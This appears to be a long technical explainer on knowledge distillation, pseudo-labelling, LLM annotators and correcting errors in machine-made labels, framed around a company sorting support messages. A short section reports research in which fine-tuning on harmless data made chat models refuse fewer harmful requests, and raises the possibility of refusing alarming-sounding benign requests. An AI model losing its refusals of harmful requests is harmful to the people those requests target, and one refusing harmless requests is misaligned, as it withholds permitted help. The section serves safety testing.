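Yao and colleagues tested five distilled reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Averaged over both sets, every student scored between 0.4 and 9.6 points lower than the model it started from. R1's 8-billion-weight student, built on Llama, lost the most, falling from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. The 70-billion-weight student rose from 74.1% to 75.2% on TriviaQA but fell from 21.9% to 16.9% on SimpleQA. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found that students of R1 gave more untruthful answers on three other tests.

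Some of the missing facts may still be in the weights. One student with 7 billion weights kept returning to the same flawed line of thought in 17.9% of its wrong TriviaQA answers, sometimes until it ran out of space. A larger model, trained on written solutions and then by reinforcement learning, did this in 5.8% of its wrong answers. All four models trained in both of these stages improved on both sets of questions. But these were finished models from different developers, so their training differed in many other ways.

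To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11.0 to 18.3 points for Qwen3-14B, but only from 11.2 to 12.7 for R1's 14-billion-weight student. Yao and colleagues also report that signals inside distilled models are less useful for predicting whether an answer will be right. That result is hard to trust, because nine of the ten figures in the table for it are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores.

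### Uneven effects on classes and groups

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some classes falls. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) trained five teachers and five students for each setting, then compared the distilled students with students trained on labels alone. On ImageNet, distillation at a temperature of 10 raised a small network's accuracy from 68.6% to 70.8%, but accuracy on 408 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to overall accuracy, some for better and some for worse.

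The significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The count of 408 is far above that, but some of the other counts are closer to chance. At a temperature of 2, the test flagged 77 classes on ImageNet and 5 of 100 on CIFAR-100, and chance alone would produce the CIFAR-100 result.

In the same study, distillation reduced differences in how models treated groups of people. One test used a small language model, DistilBERT, to identify toxic posts. It measured the gaps between racial groups in how often the model caught toxic posts about them and how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones. The larger of the two gaps was 6.4 points for students trained on labels, 3.0 points for students distilled at a temperature of 9, and 1.1 points for the teacher. Distillation also narrowed the gap between younger and older people in a test of recognising smiles in photographs. In both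 tests, the teacher treated the groups more equally than students trained without it. A biased teacher could widen these gaps instead, which a later section covers.

The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments do not test rare classes, because both datasets have about the same number of photographs in each class. Rare classes are the company's main worry, because missed fraud reports barely change overall accuracy. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou cite work by Lukasik and colleagues in which self-distillation raised overall accuracy but lowered it for certain classes. They also cite studies in which pruning and quantization worsened results for under-represented groups. A company that distils a model and then quantizes it should therefore test the quantized model.

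### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Imitation can make a student model safer. As Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA on more of ChatGPT's conversations, its text became less toxic, because it learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Before this training, LLaMA didn't usually decline them.

A student that refuses harmful requests before distillation can refuse fewer of them afterwards. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues described earlier, Llama 2 Chat gave more harmful responses after training on Alpaca. An OpenAI model had written Alpaca's answers, so this was effectively distillation on hard labels. I don't think the two results really conflict.

 

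In each case the student became more like its training text. The text from ChatGPT mixed answers and refusals, while Alpaca contained almost only ordinary answers. Tests by Cao and colleagues in 2026 showed that newer chat models also refuse less often after training on harmless text.

On-policy distillation may do less damage, because training a model on its own responses tends to cause less forgetting. But the teacher scores only responses to the prompts the company supplies. If those prompts include no harmful requests, the loss does not directly reward refusals.

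The obvious fix is to add harmful requests, with the teacher's refusals, to the training data. Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that students readily learn to refuse, but their test measured toxic language, not whether a persistent user could get round the refusals. A student might also learn how to word a refusal without learning when to refuse, much as R1's students learned to write at length without learning when length helps. The company should therefore test the student on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a customer asking how to kill a frozen app.

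### Distillation into a model that is already trained

The students discussed so far mostly had something to learn and little to lose on the task itself. A student already trained for the same task as its teacher can also lose what it knows. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, compared 466 pairs of trained ImageNet networks and found that each network in a pair could correct some of the other's mistakes. Even when the teacher was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the student, the teacher was right and the student wrong on about 2% of all photographs. These photographs were concentrated in a few related classes.

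Standard distillation was a poor way to pass this knowledge on. In 400 teacher-student pairings trained on a tenth of ImageNet, typically only about a third of the teachers improved a given student. The student usually lost more knowledge than it gained, particularly with a weaker teacher. Training on all of ImageNet was less harmful: on average, four of eight students gained at most 0.33 points, and the other four lost up to 0.51.

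Roth and colleagues' remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the original student. For each example, the student trains on the probabilities of either the teacher or the frozen copy, whichever gives the correct answer the higher probability. If a message is about billing, and the teacher gives billing 60% while the frozen copy gives it 80%, the student trains on the frozen copy's probabilities, which preserves what it knew. This raised the typical success rate from 32.5% to 92.5%, and all eight students improved on the full dataset, by 0.15 to 0.65 points.

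The method also works without labels if it uses whichever model is more confident about each photograph. This version chose the teacher for 72% of the photographs that only the teacher got right, and for 9% of those that only the student got right. Learning from three teachers in turn gave larger gains than learning from the best one alone, though starting with the strongest teacher could cause more forgetting.

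### Tests that reveal the losses

Agreement with the teacher is the easiest test to run because it needs no labels. The company should keep, say, 5,000 messages from its archive out of training for this test, since agreement on messages the student trained on may be misleadingly high. It also needs a baseline, such as a student of the same size trained only on the clerks' labels. If that student agrees with the teacher on 88% of messages and the distilled student on 89%, distillation has passed on little of the teacher's particular behaviour. A clerk can then read a hundred of the disagreements and decide which model was right.

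Measuring accuracy for each kind of message requires labelled examples, and a random sample won't contain enough of the rare kinds. With 100 labelled messages of each kind, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about six points, which is small enough to detect a serious loss. Checking ten kinds at the usual 5% threshold gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the company should repeat any worrying result on fresh messages. It can also use the labelled messages to check whether the student's confidence matches its accuracy.

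The third test compares the student with the teacher on inputs unlike the training set, such as live chat, messages in imperfect English or questions about a new product. If both models' scores drop by ten points, the messages are probably just harder, but if only the student's score drops, distillation has failed to pass on something the teacher can do. For a student that writes replies, the test should also include factual questions, detailed instructions and requests it ought to refuse. The company should run this test before choosing between candidate students, because the one with the best score on familiar messages may have lost the most on other inputs.

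## How a pre-trained model relabels a dataset

In the simplest kind of relabelling, a model trained on the company's 1,300 labelled messages labels the 200,000 in the archive, and a new model trains on both sets. This is called self-training or pseudo-labelling, and it is much older than deep learning. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) cites a paper on it from 1965.

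### From raw data to a new model

The company runs the model on the archive once and stores either soft or hard labels. Hard labels hold less information but are easier for clerks to check.

The company then discards doubtful labels. The usual rule keeps the top answer only if its probability reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat y = \operatorname{argmax}_k\, p_k \quad\text{if}\quad \max_k p_k \ge \tau$$

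A threshold of 75% would remove the message about a double charge and a broken login page, because its probability for billing is only 61%. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that a higher threshold lets in fewer errors but leaves fewer examples. A single threshold may also remove most messages of a kind that is hard for the model to classify, such as fraud reports. The FlexMatch method therefore sets a separate threshold for each class, while SoftMatch gives low-confidence examples less weight instead of removing them.

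Several models can also vote on a label. If three of four models choose billing and the other chooses login trouble, the label becomes 75% billing and 25% login trouble. Zhang, Mai and colleagues found that averaging votes worked better than averaging probabilities, since an overconfident model can dominate the average. With voting, they kept every label and used no threshold. They recommend two to four models, because adding more brought little benefit.

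Next, the company mixes the machine's labels with the clerks'. Zoph and colleagues filled half of each training batch with human-labelled examples and half with machine-labelled ones. With the company's numbers, the new model would train on each clerk-labelled message about 150 times as often as on each machine-labelled one. Their loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big(L_h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar L_h}{\bar L_p}\,L_p\Big)$$

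where $L_h$ is the loss on human labels, $L_p$ is the loss on pseudo-labels, the bars mark running averages, and $\alpha$ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The ratio puts both losses on the same scale. Without it, training was sometimes unstable. In one series of experiments, the best $\alpha$ was 3 with a fifth of the human labels and 0.5 with all of them, so pseudo-labels deserved less weight when human labels were plentiful.

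The new model can start from the labeller's weights or from random ones. In Zoph and colleagues' tests, both led to similar accuracy, but training from random weights took 2.25 times as long on average. If the new model beats the old one on messages that clerks have labelled, it can relabel the archive and the company can repeat the process. But repetition can reinforce mistakes, which the next section covers.

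### Missing, poor and incomplete labels

The company's archive has no labels. Relabelling can also replace poor labels, or add to labels that are correct but incomplete.

Zoph and colleagues tested replacing human labels with a model's labels on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have traced the outlines of objects. About 1,500 photographs have careful outlines, and another 9,000 have rougher ones. A network trained on the careful set scored 85.2 for how well its outlines overlapped with the true ones. Adding the 9,000 photographs with their human outlines lowered the score to 84.8, but adding them with outlines drawn by a model trained on the careful set raised it to 86.7.

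These results used strong augmentation, meaning heavy random changes to the training pictures. With only simple flips and crops, the rough human outlines did help, by 0.8 points, but the machine-made outlines helped more, by 1.7 points. Likewise, if the company had 20,000 old messages that a contractor had sorted carelessly, it might do better to ignore the contractor's labels and have its own model re-sort them.

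### ReLabel

The ReLabel project shows what a model can add to incomplete labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a photograph labelled "ox" may also show a barn and a fence. Random cropping makes this worse, because a crop labelled "ox" may show only the fence. Yun and colleagues estimate that 8% of crops miss the labelled object entirely. Correcting the labels by hand is impractical. In an earlier project, five experts took over three months to list the objects in 2,000 photographs. At that rate, they would need about 160 years for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

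Yun and colleagues chose EfficientNet-L2 as the labeller. This classifier had trained on a separate collection of 300 million photographs before training on ImageNet. It normally averages its features over the whole picture before computing class scores, but they removed the averaging and computed scores at each point of a 15 by 15 grid. When a new network trains on a crop, the program averages the scores from the part of the grid that the crop covers and applies softmax. Each crop therefore gets its own soft label, although the labeller ran only once. This avoids the mismatch that Beyer and colleagues found between stored outputs and new crops.

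The labeller can name several objects in an image even though it learned from images with one label each. If half of a set of similar photographs of an ox beside a barn are labelled "ox" and the other half "barn", cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 50%.

Storing all 1,000 scores at every point would take about a terabyte. Keeping only the top five predictions reduced this to 10 gigabytes.

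The researchers then trained a ResNet-50, a common medium-sized network, on different versions of the labels:

| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original human labels | 77.5% |
| Machine: one hard label per photograph | 77.5% |
| Machine: one hard label per crop | 78.4% |
| Machine: one soft label per photograph | 78.5% |
| Machine: one soft label per crop (ReLabel) | 78.9% |
| ReLabel averaged with the original labels | 78.3% |
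| ReLabel with a weaker labeller, EfficientNet-B1 | 76.1% |

Replacing a person's single label with a model's did not help, even though the model was one of the best classifiers of its time. The improvement came from recording what else was in the picture and where, which the human labels left out. The company should therefore expect little from replacing its clerks' careful labels with a model's hard labels.

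The weaker labeller lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A network of the same design scored 79.2% when Yun and colleagues trained it on the original labels, so the labeller was probably more accurate than the ResNet-50 trained on its labels. A labeller that is more accurate than the new model still does not help if its labels are worse than the ones they replace.

Averaging ReLabel with the original labels also reduced the gain, probably because it brought back labels that were wrong for many crops. Removing photographs whose label did not match a strong classifier's prediction reached only 78.1%. Larger networks could gain more from ReLabel, and a ResNet-101 improved from 78.1% to 80.7%.

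Labelling all the photographs took about 10 GPU-hours, which Yun and colleagues put at 3.3% of the time needed to train a ResNet-50. Using the stored labels added 0.5% to training time. Ordinary distillation takes much longer because the teacher has to process every crop. With EfficientNet-B7 as the teacher, it reached 79.0% accuracy in 78 GPU-days, while ReLabel reached 78.8% in 13.6 GPU-days. Running the teacher therefore added more than four times the original training time. Distilling from EfficientNet-L2 would have taken an estimated 160 GPU-days. These figures exclude the time others spent training the labeller, whose weights were already public.

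### Pseudo-labels against ImageNet weights

Zoph and colleagues compared relabelling with transfer learning on object detection, in which a network names each object in an image and draws a box around it. They used COCO, a collection of 118,000 photographs with human-drawn boxes, and 1.2 million extra photographs from ImageNet.

For transfer learning, the detector started from the weights of a network trained to classify the ImageNet photographs. For relabelling, the researchers ignored ImageNet's labels. They trained a detector on COCO, had it draw boxes on the ImageNet photographs, kept the boxes that scored at least 0.5, and trained a new detector on both collections. The table gives average precision (out of 100) with the strongest augmentation.

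| Share of COCO labels | Random start | ImageNet weights | Pseudo-labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 |

With all the COCO labels, starting from ImageNet weights lowered the score by 1.0 point, a case of negative transfer, while training with pseudo-labels on the ImageNet photographs raised it by 1.3. With a fifth of the labels, both methods helped, and together they raised the score by 5.3 points, close to the sum of their separate gains. With half the labels or more, combining ImageNet weights with pseudo-labels gave a worse result than pseudo-labels alone.

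The benefit of ImageNet weights also depended on the strength of the augmentation. With all the labels and only flips and crops, starting from those weights added 0.3 points. Strong augmentation helps the model learn more from the labelled pictures, so the old weights probably have less to add.

Zoph and colleagues suspect that pre-training did poorly because it takes no account of the later task. A network can learn to recognise a dog without learning where the dog is, but a detector has to locate it. Pseudo-labels consist of boxes, so a network trained on them learns the new task directly.

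However, fine-tuning from pre-trained weights was 1.3 to 8 times faster than training from random ones. With a fifth of the labels, fine-tuning took 5,625 steps, training from scratch took 45,000, and training with pseudo-labels took 90,000 steps that each used twice as many pictures. Relabelling also takes time to train and run the labeller.

### How far the result still holds

Classification weights still look like a poor start for a detector with plenty of labels, but other kinds of pre-training have improved. *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* (2022) repeated the comparison on COCO with vision transformers, a newer type of network. Detectors that started from ImageNet classification weights scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than those that started from random weights. Starting from a masked autoencoder, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts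 of pictures, raised the score over a random start by 3.1 points for a medium-sized network and 4.6 for a large one.

*Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same pattern, with gains of up to 1.4 points for the medium-sized network. Pre-trained networks also trained about four times as fast. Zoph and colleagues had tested one label-free method, SimCLR, which did no better than classification. Their result therefore applies only to the kinds of pre-training they tried.

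The advantage of pseudo-labels has also become less certain, since modern pre-trained models need fewer labels. Zhang, Mai and colleagues tested six image tasks with 1 to 80 labels per class, starting from CLIP and DINOv2, another widely used image model. Across four combinations of model and tuning method, plain self-training changed average accuracy by −3.1 to +1.1 points compared with fine-tuning on the human labels alone. When several models voted on the pseudo-labels, the gain was 4.8 to 9.9 points.

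The company should therefore first test how well its tuned sorter works without the archive. If it then tries relabelling, having two or three different models vote on each label would probably work better than training one model on its own labels.

### Rewritten captions

Relabelling now also includes writing descriptions in ordinary language. Models that connect pictures with text often learn from web captions, many of which barely describe the picture. In *OpenVision 2* (2025), replacing these captions with machine-written ones raised the score on questions about text in photographs from 51.8 to 56.9.

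Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, combined machine captions with stored outputs from teacher models. In one experiment, they trained a small model on 12.8 million pictures and measured how well it classified ImageNet photographs and matched pictures with captions:

| Added to the web captions | Classification | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9 | 48.5 |
| Machine captions | 54.9 | 70.7 |
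| Teacher outputs | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| Both | 63.0 | 74.1 |

Captions helped more with matching and teacher outputs helped more with classification, so both were worth having. The dataset also records how the program altered each picture for the teachers, so that the new model can train on the same version. ReLabel used a grid to solve the same cropping problem.

With additions from later versions of the captioner and teachers, training reached a given accuracy with 3.3 times fewer examples than on the same pictures without the additions, and each training step took no longer. *MobileCLIP* (2023) notes that the additions need to be created only once and can be reused in many training runs.

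Models trained on machine-written captions also pick up the captions' style. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate pictures from text and found that the choice of captioning model made a substantial difference. Caption length mattered too. On a test with short prompts, a model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 out of 1, while one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the long-caption model's score to 0.49. When a language model expanded the prompts into full paragraphs, the long-caption model scored 0.73 and the short-caption model 0.60. The long-caption model had learned more, but it could use what it had learned only when the prompts resembled its training captions.

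The style of machine captions can also be harmful in itself. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that machine captions made it easier to match videos with text but lowered accuracy at classifying the videos. The suspected cause was repetitive wording, which a small language model removed by rewriting the captions.

### Machine-transcribed speech

Training a speech recogniser requires transcripts, which take people a long time to write. Only about a third of the 152,363 hours of audio used to train *FAMA* (2025), an English and Italian speech model, have reference transcripts, and the rest have machine-made ones. For the industrial system described in the *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025), several recognisers transcribed the audio.

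Filtering is important here because speech recognisers sometimes output words that nobody said during silence or noise. *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR* (2026) keeps only segments where the model's confidence exceeds 75%.

Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method for *Granary*, a dataset in 25 European languages. They ran OpenAI's recogniser Whisper twice on each recording, first to identify the language and then to transcribe it. They discarded recordings in the wrong language and transcripts with repeated phrases or implausibly long words. They also removed transcripts with too many or too few characters for the length of the audio, or with phrases that Whisper often outputs when nobody has said them, such as "Thank you very much". A language model then corrected the punctuation and capital letters. If its version differed from Whisper's by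 more than 5% of the characters, the researchers kept Whisper's.

The filter kept 643,000 of the 1.06 million hours of audio. To test it, the researchers trained one English speech recogniser on 14,000 hours of the audio it kept and another on 23,500 hours that had passed a looser filter. Across a standard set of tests, the first got 12.57% of words wrong and the second 12.68%, so the stricter filter gave about the same accuracy with 40% less audio.

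### Language models as annotators

Even if the company had no sorter of its own, it could have a general language model label the archive from written instructions.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared the labels of crowd workers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as training data. The task was to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Labelling 3,800 comments cost $316 with crowd workers, and labelling about 26,000 cost $28 with GPT-5.2. The researchers trained four small language models on each set and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. These are the results for two of the four, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives hostile and other comments equal weight:

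| Training labels | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowd workers | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Three of the four models did better when trained on the large machine-labelled set than on the human labels. The exception was german-bert, which also did worse with more machine labels than with fewer. Careful clerks might have produced better human labels for training, since only one crowd worker judged each comment and the workers often disagreed.

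The wording of the instructions also mattered. GPT-5.2 did best when it answered two separate questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When it answered a single overall question instead, the models trained on 3,800 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. Human annotators had also struggled with the single question, and Hakimi and colleagues had originally split it to help them agree. The wording made much less difference with the larger set.

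Models trained on machine labels were more confident in their errors than models trained on human labels. With labels from GPT-5.2, 11% to 30% of the errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. If the company sent only low-confidence messages to a clerk, more mistakes would go unchecked.

Labelling the archive would cost about $220 at GPT-5.2's price per comment, compared with about $16,600 at the crowd workers' rate. The company's messages are probably longer than TikTok comments, so the real cost would be higher. Prices vary widely between models. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), labelling 1,000 texts cost less than 3 cents with DeepSeek-V3 and 65 cents with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Shifting part of the work to small models cut both costs by about two-thirds.

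People still have work to do when the judgements are harder. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people scoring the stories reached 0.872, while three large models reached 0.725 to 0.794 with a human annotator. A smaller model that the researchers ran themselves reached only 0.530. It also took 38 hours and cost about 51 yuan in computing, whereas the large models each finished all 64 stories within half an hour for less than one yuan. The whole machine-assisted process still took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 by hand.

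The company can make the same comparison before it pays for the whole archive. Two clerks could independently sort the same 300 messages, and the company could then check whether the model agrees with each clerk about as often as the clerks agree with each other.

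## How errors in machine-made labels spread

Suppose the company wants to know how many of its 200,000 archived messages are complaints. The true share is 5%, or 10,000 messages. A model labels the whole archive, and it correctly labels 90% of the complaints and 90% of the other messages. It finds 9,000 of the complaints, but it also labels 19,000 of the 190,000 other messages as complaints. The model's count is 28,000 complaints, or 14% of the archive, and about two-thirds of those are not complaints.

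A larger archive would make the 14% figure look more certain without correcting it. The usual margin of error is 1.5 points with 2,000 messages and 0.15 points with 200,000, but it covers only chance variation in which messages the company received.

### Errors that repeat

Even random errors make a rare kind look more common in this way, because for every message the labeller could miss, there are 19 it could wrongly add. Random errors do less harm when the labels are used to train another model. If a labeller picks the wrong kind for a random tenth of the double-charge messages, the student trains on nine right labels for every wrong one and can still learn the right answer.

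A model tends to give similar inputs the same label. If it labels "Thanks so much for charging me twice" as praise, it will probably mislabel most sarcastic thanks the same way. Because these wrong labels are consistent, a student model trained on them learns to treat sarcastic thanks as praise. Adding more sarcastic messages labelled by the same model reinforces the mistake.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had language models judge whether about 2,900 tweets by US legislators were uncivil, then compared the five best setups in pairs. On average, both setups in a pair were wrong on 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong, whereas unrelated errors would have given about 13%. Two of the five setups used the same model with different prompts,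 but even the least similar pair reached 44%.

Shared errors limit what voting among models can achieve. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) explains that methods using several models rely on the hope that each will fail independently. If three models each independently mislabel a random tenth of the messages, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% if they all mislabel the same tenth.

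All five setups misjudged 298 of the tweets. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on people's labels, got 182 of those right, but the other five would have outvoted it. A company that uses voting should therefore include different types of model and check the result against its clerks' labels.

### Confirmation bias

In self-training, a network learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones. It can become more certain of its mistakes and harder to correct. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias.

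Suppose the message about a double charge and a broken login page, which the network scored 61% for billing, really belongs under login trouble. If the pseudo-label is a hard "billing", training pushes the billing score up, just as a clerk's label would. The network might soon give billing 90% without any new evidence. With a soft pseudo-label, the target is the network's own 61%, so the slope of the loss is zero and the message doesn't change the network at first.

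Arazo and colleagues used soft pseudo-labels, but they also added a term to the loss that favoured confident answers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with human labels for only some of the photographs and tried two remedies. One was mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions and so discourages extreme confidence. The other was to put at least 16 human-labelled photographs in every batch of 100. With 500 human labels in total, a batch would otherwise contain about one. These are the error rates:

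| Method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on the 500 human labels alone misclassified 43.6% of its test pictures. It was trained with stronger augmentation and tested on different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but plain pseudo-labelling seems to have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled photographs.

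Confirmation bias is worse when human labels are scarce, and much of it may arise early in training, according to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022). The company averages 130 training labels per kind of message, more than the 50 per class in the harder CIFAR-10 test, but it has only about 13 for fraud. Arazo and colleagues tested their remedies only on datasets with equally common classes, so the remedies may not protect the fraud reports.

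### What a confidence threshold misses

A confidence threshold removes errors that the labeller made with low confidence. Suppose the labeller makes 20,000 errors in the archive, and a threshold discards 30,000 messages, 12,000 of them mislabelled. The error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%. The remaining 8,000 errors, such as the sarcastic thanks, were made with high confidence, and they are the most likely to follow a pattern that a student can learn.

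Raising the threshold further does not solve this, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident right answer. The models that Hakimi and colleagues trained on GPT-5.2's labels made many such mistakes. Repeated self-training makes this worse, because the network grows more confident in its mistakes and more of them pass the same threshold each time.

Clerks should therefore read a random sample of the messages that pass the threshold, as well as those that fail it.

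### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

People often label text to compare groups, and the comparison can be misleading if the labelling errors differ between the groups. Suppose 5% of the messages a company receives from each of two countries are complaints. The labeller finds 90% of the complaints in both, but it wrongly flags 10% of the other messages from the first country and 15% from the second, where customers write more bluntly. The measured complaint rates are then 14% and about 19%, and the company might look for a nonexistent problem in the second country.

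*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) showed in a simulation that a more accurate labeller can distort a study's estimate more than a less accurate one. The simulation used 10,000 artificial patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 in the statistical model. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate, but missed side effects mainly in one group of patients, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

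Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens with real texts. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the machine labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels at the usual 5% significance threshold.

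The study's measure of risk gives equal weight to two error rates. The first is how often machine labels showed a significant difference when human labels showed none. The second is how often machine labels missed or reversed a significant difference that human labels showed. The average risk was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Labels chosen at random would have given 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than guessing. By task, the risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and similar subjects.

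Conclusions near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with false positive rates of up to about 70%. Some of these conclusions would probably also have changed with a second set of human labels. But the risk of error stayed high well away from the threshold. Baumann and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the human results made little difference.

The risk did not correlate significantly with how well people agreed on a task, so a company can't assume that a task is safe to automate because its clerks find it easy. This evidence is rather weak, though, because the researchers had removed texts on which people disagreed. Most of the tasks therefore had perfect agreement, which left little variation to test.

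An analyst can also choose the model and prompt that give a convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to about 70%.

### Newer models

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but labels from newer ones can still reverse a conclusion. In the study of legislators' tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tried ten combinations of model and prompt, using models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. All ten combinations produced labels that showed the opposite, eight of them significantly. RoBERTa's labels gave nearly the same result as the human ones, perhaps because it had learned from the human coders what counted as uncivil.

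On two other datasets, one about threats in news articles and one about negative political advertising, the best language models came close to the human result. But without human labels, nobody can tell whether the same is true of another dataset.

A correct total is weak evidence that the labels are right. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three older models, each with 7 billion weights, label tweets, 43% of which were hate speech. Two of the models labelled 71% and 75% of the tweets as hateful. The third labelled exactly 43% as hateful, but only because its errors cancelled. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. These errors would not have cancelled in a collection with less hate speech.

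### Correcting the figure with a random sample

The simplest correction is to have people label a random sample and compare their labels with the machine's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for a share or an average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

The first term is the machine's figure for the $N$ messages in the archive. The second is the machine's average error on the $n$ messages that clerks have also labelled. Here $f(x_i)$ is the machine's label and $y_i$ is the clerk's, with 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else.

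Suppose clerks label 1,000 random messages and find 50 complaints. The machine labels the same messages and flags 45 of those complaints and 95 other messages, 140 in all. Its complaint rate for the sample is therefore 14% instead of 5%, which is 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from the machine's 14% figure for the archive gives 5%, which is correct.

However, the clerks' sample had already given 5% without the machine. The reason to add the machine's labels is to make the estimate more precise, and here they make it less precise:

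| Method, with 1,000 clerk labels | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Clerk labels alone | ±1.35 |
| Machine labels with the correction | ±1.89 |
| Machine labels with a tuned correction | ±1.17 |
| The plain correction, if the machine is right on 99% of each kind | ±0.63 |

The plain correction does badly because the machine's errors vary more from message to message than the clerks' labels do. The tuned version, from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), multiplies the machine's labels by a number $\lambda$ in both terms. It is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. In this example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.31.

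The machine's labels help show whether the sample was typical. If the clerks had found 58 complaints in their sample (5.8%), the machine might have flagged 150 messages there (15%), compared with 14% of the archive. The sample would then probably contain a higher share of complaints than the archive. The tuned correction would lower the clerks' 5.8% by 0.31 of the one-point difference between the machine's two percentages, to 5.5%.

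*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by roughly $R^2$, the share of the variation in human labels that the machine's labels explain. Here $R^2$ is about 25%, so 750 clerk labels combined with the machine's labels would be as good as 1,000 clerk labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the machine's full probabilities, instead of only its top answer, can also affect precision.

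All these corrections depend on how the company chooses the sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the labelled and unlabelled messages must come from the same population, and that the labeller must not have trained on the sample. If it has, it looks more accurate than it is, and the margin of error comes out too small. The company therefore can't reuse its 1,300 training messages, but it can use its 500 test messages if they are a random sample of the archive.

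### How well the corrections work in practice

Design-based supervised learning, a related correction, works for regressions and lets people label some kinds of text more often than others, as long as they know each text's chance of being selected. On the tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that it brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result, even where the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign.

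When people labelled a tenth of the tweets, adding language models' labels did not make the estimates more precise. The confidence interval was 0.25 wide with the human labels alone, 0.30 with the best model's labels added and 0.46 with the worst model's. Combining three models brought it back to about 0.25.

Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their 37 tasks. Mixing human and machine labels without correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Corrections reduced this rate substantially, in one case to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Having people label the texts the model was least confident about, instead of a random sample, made little difference.

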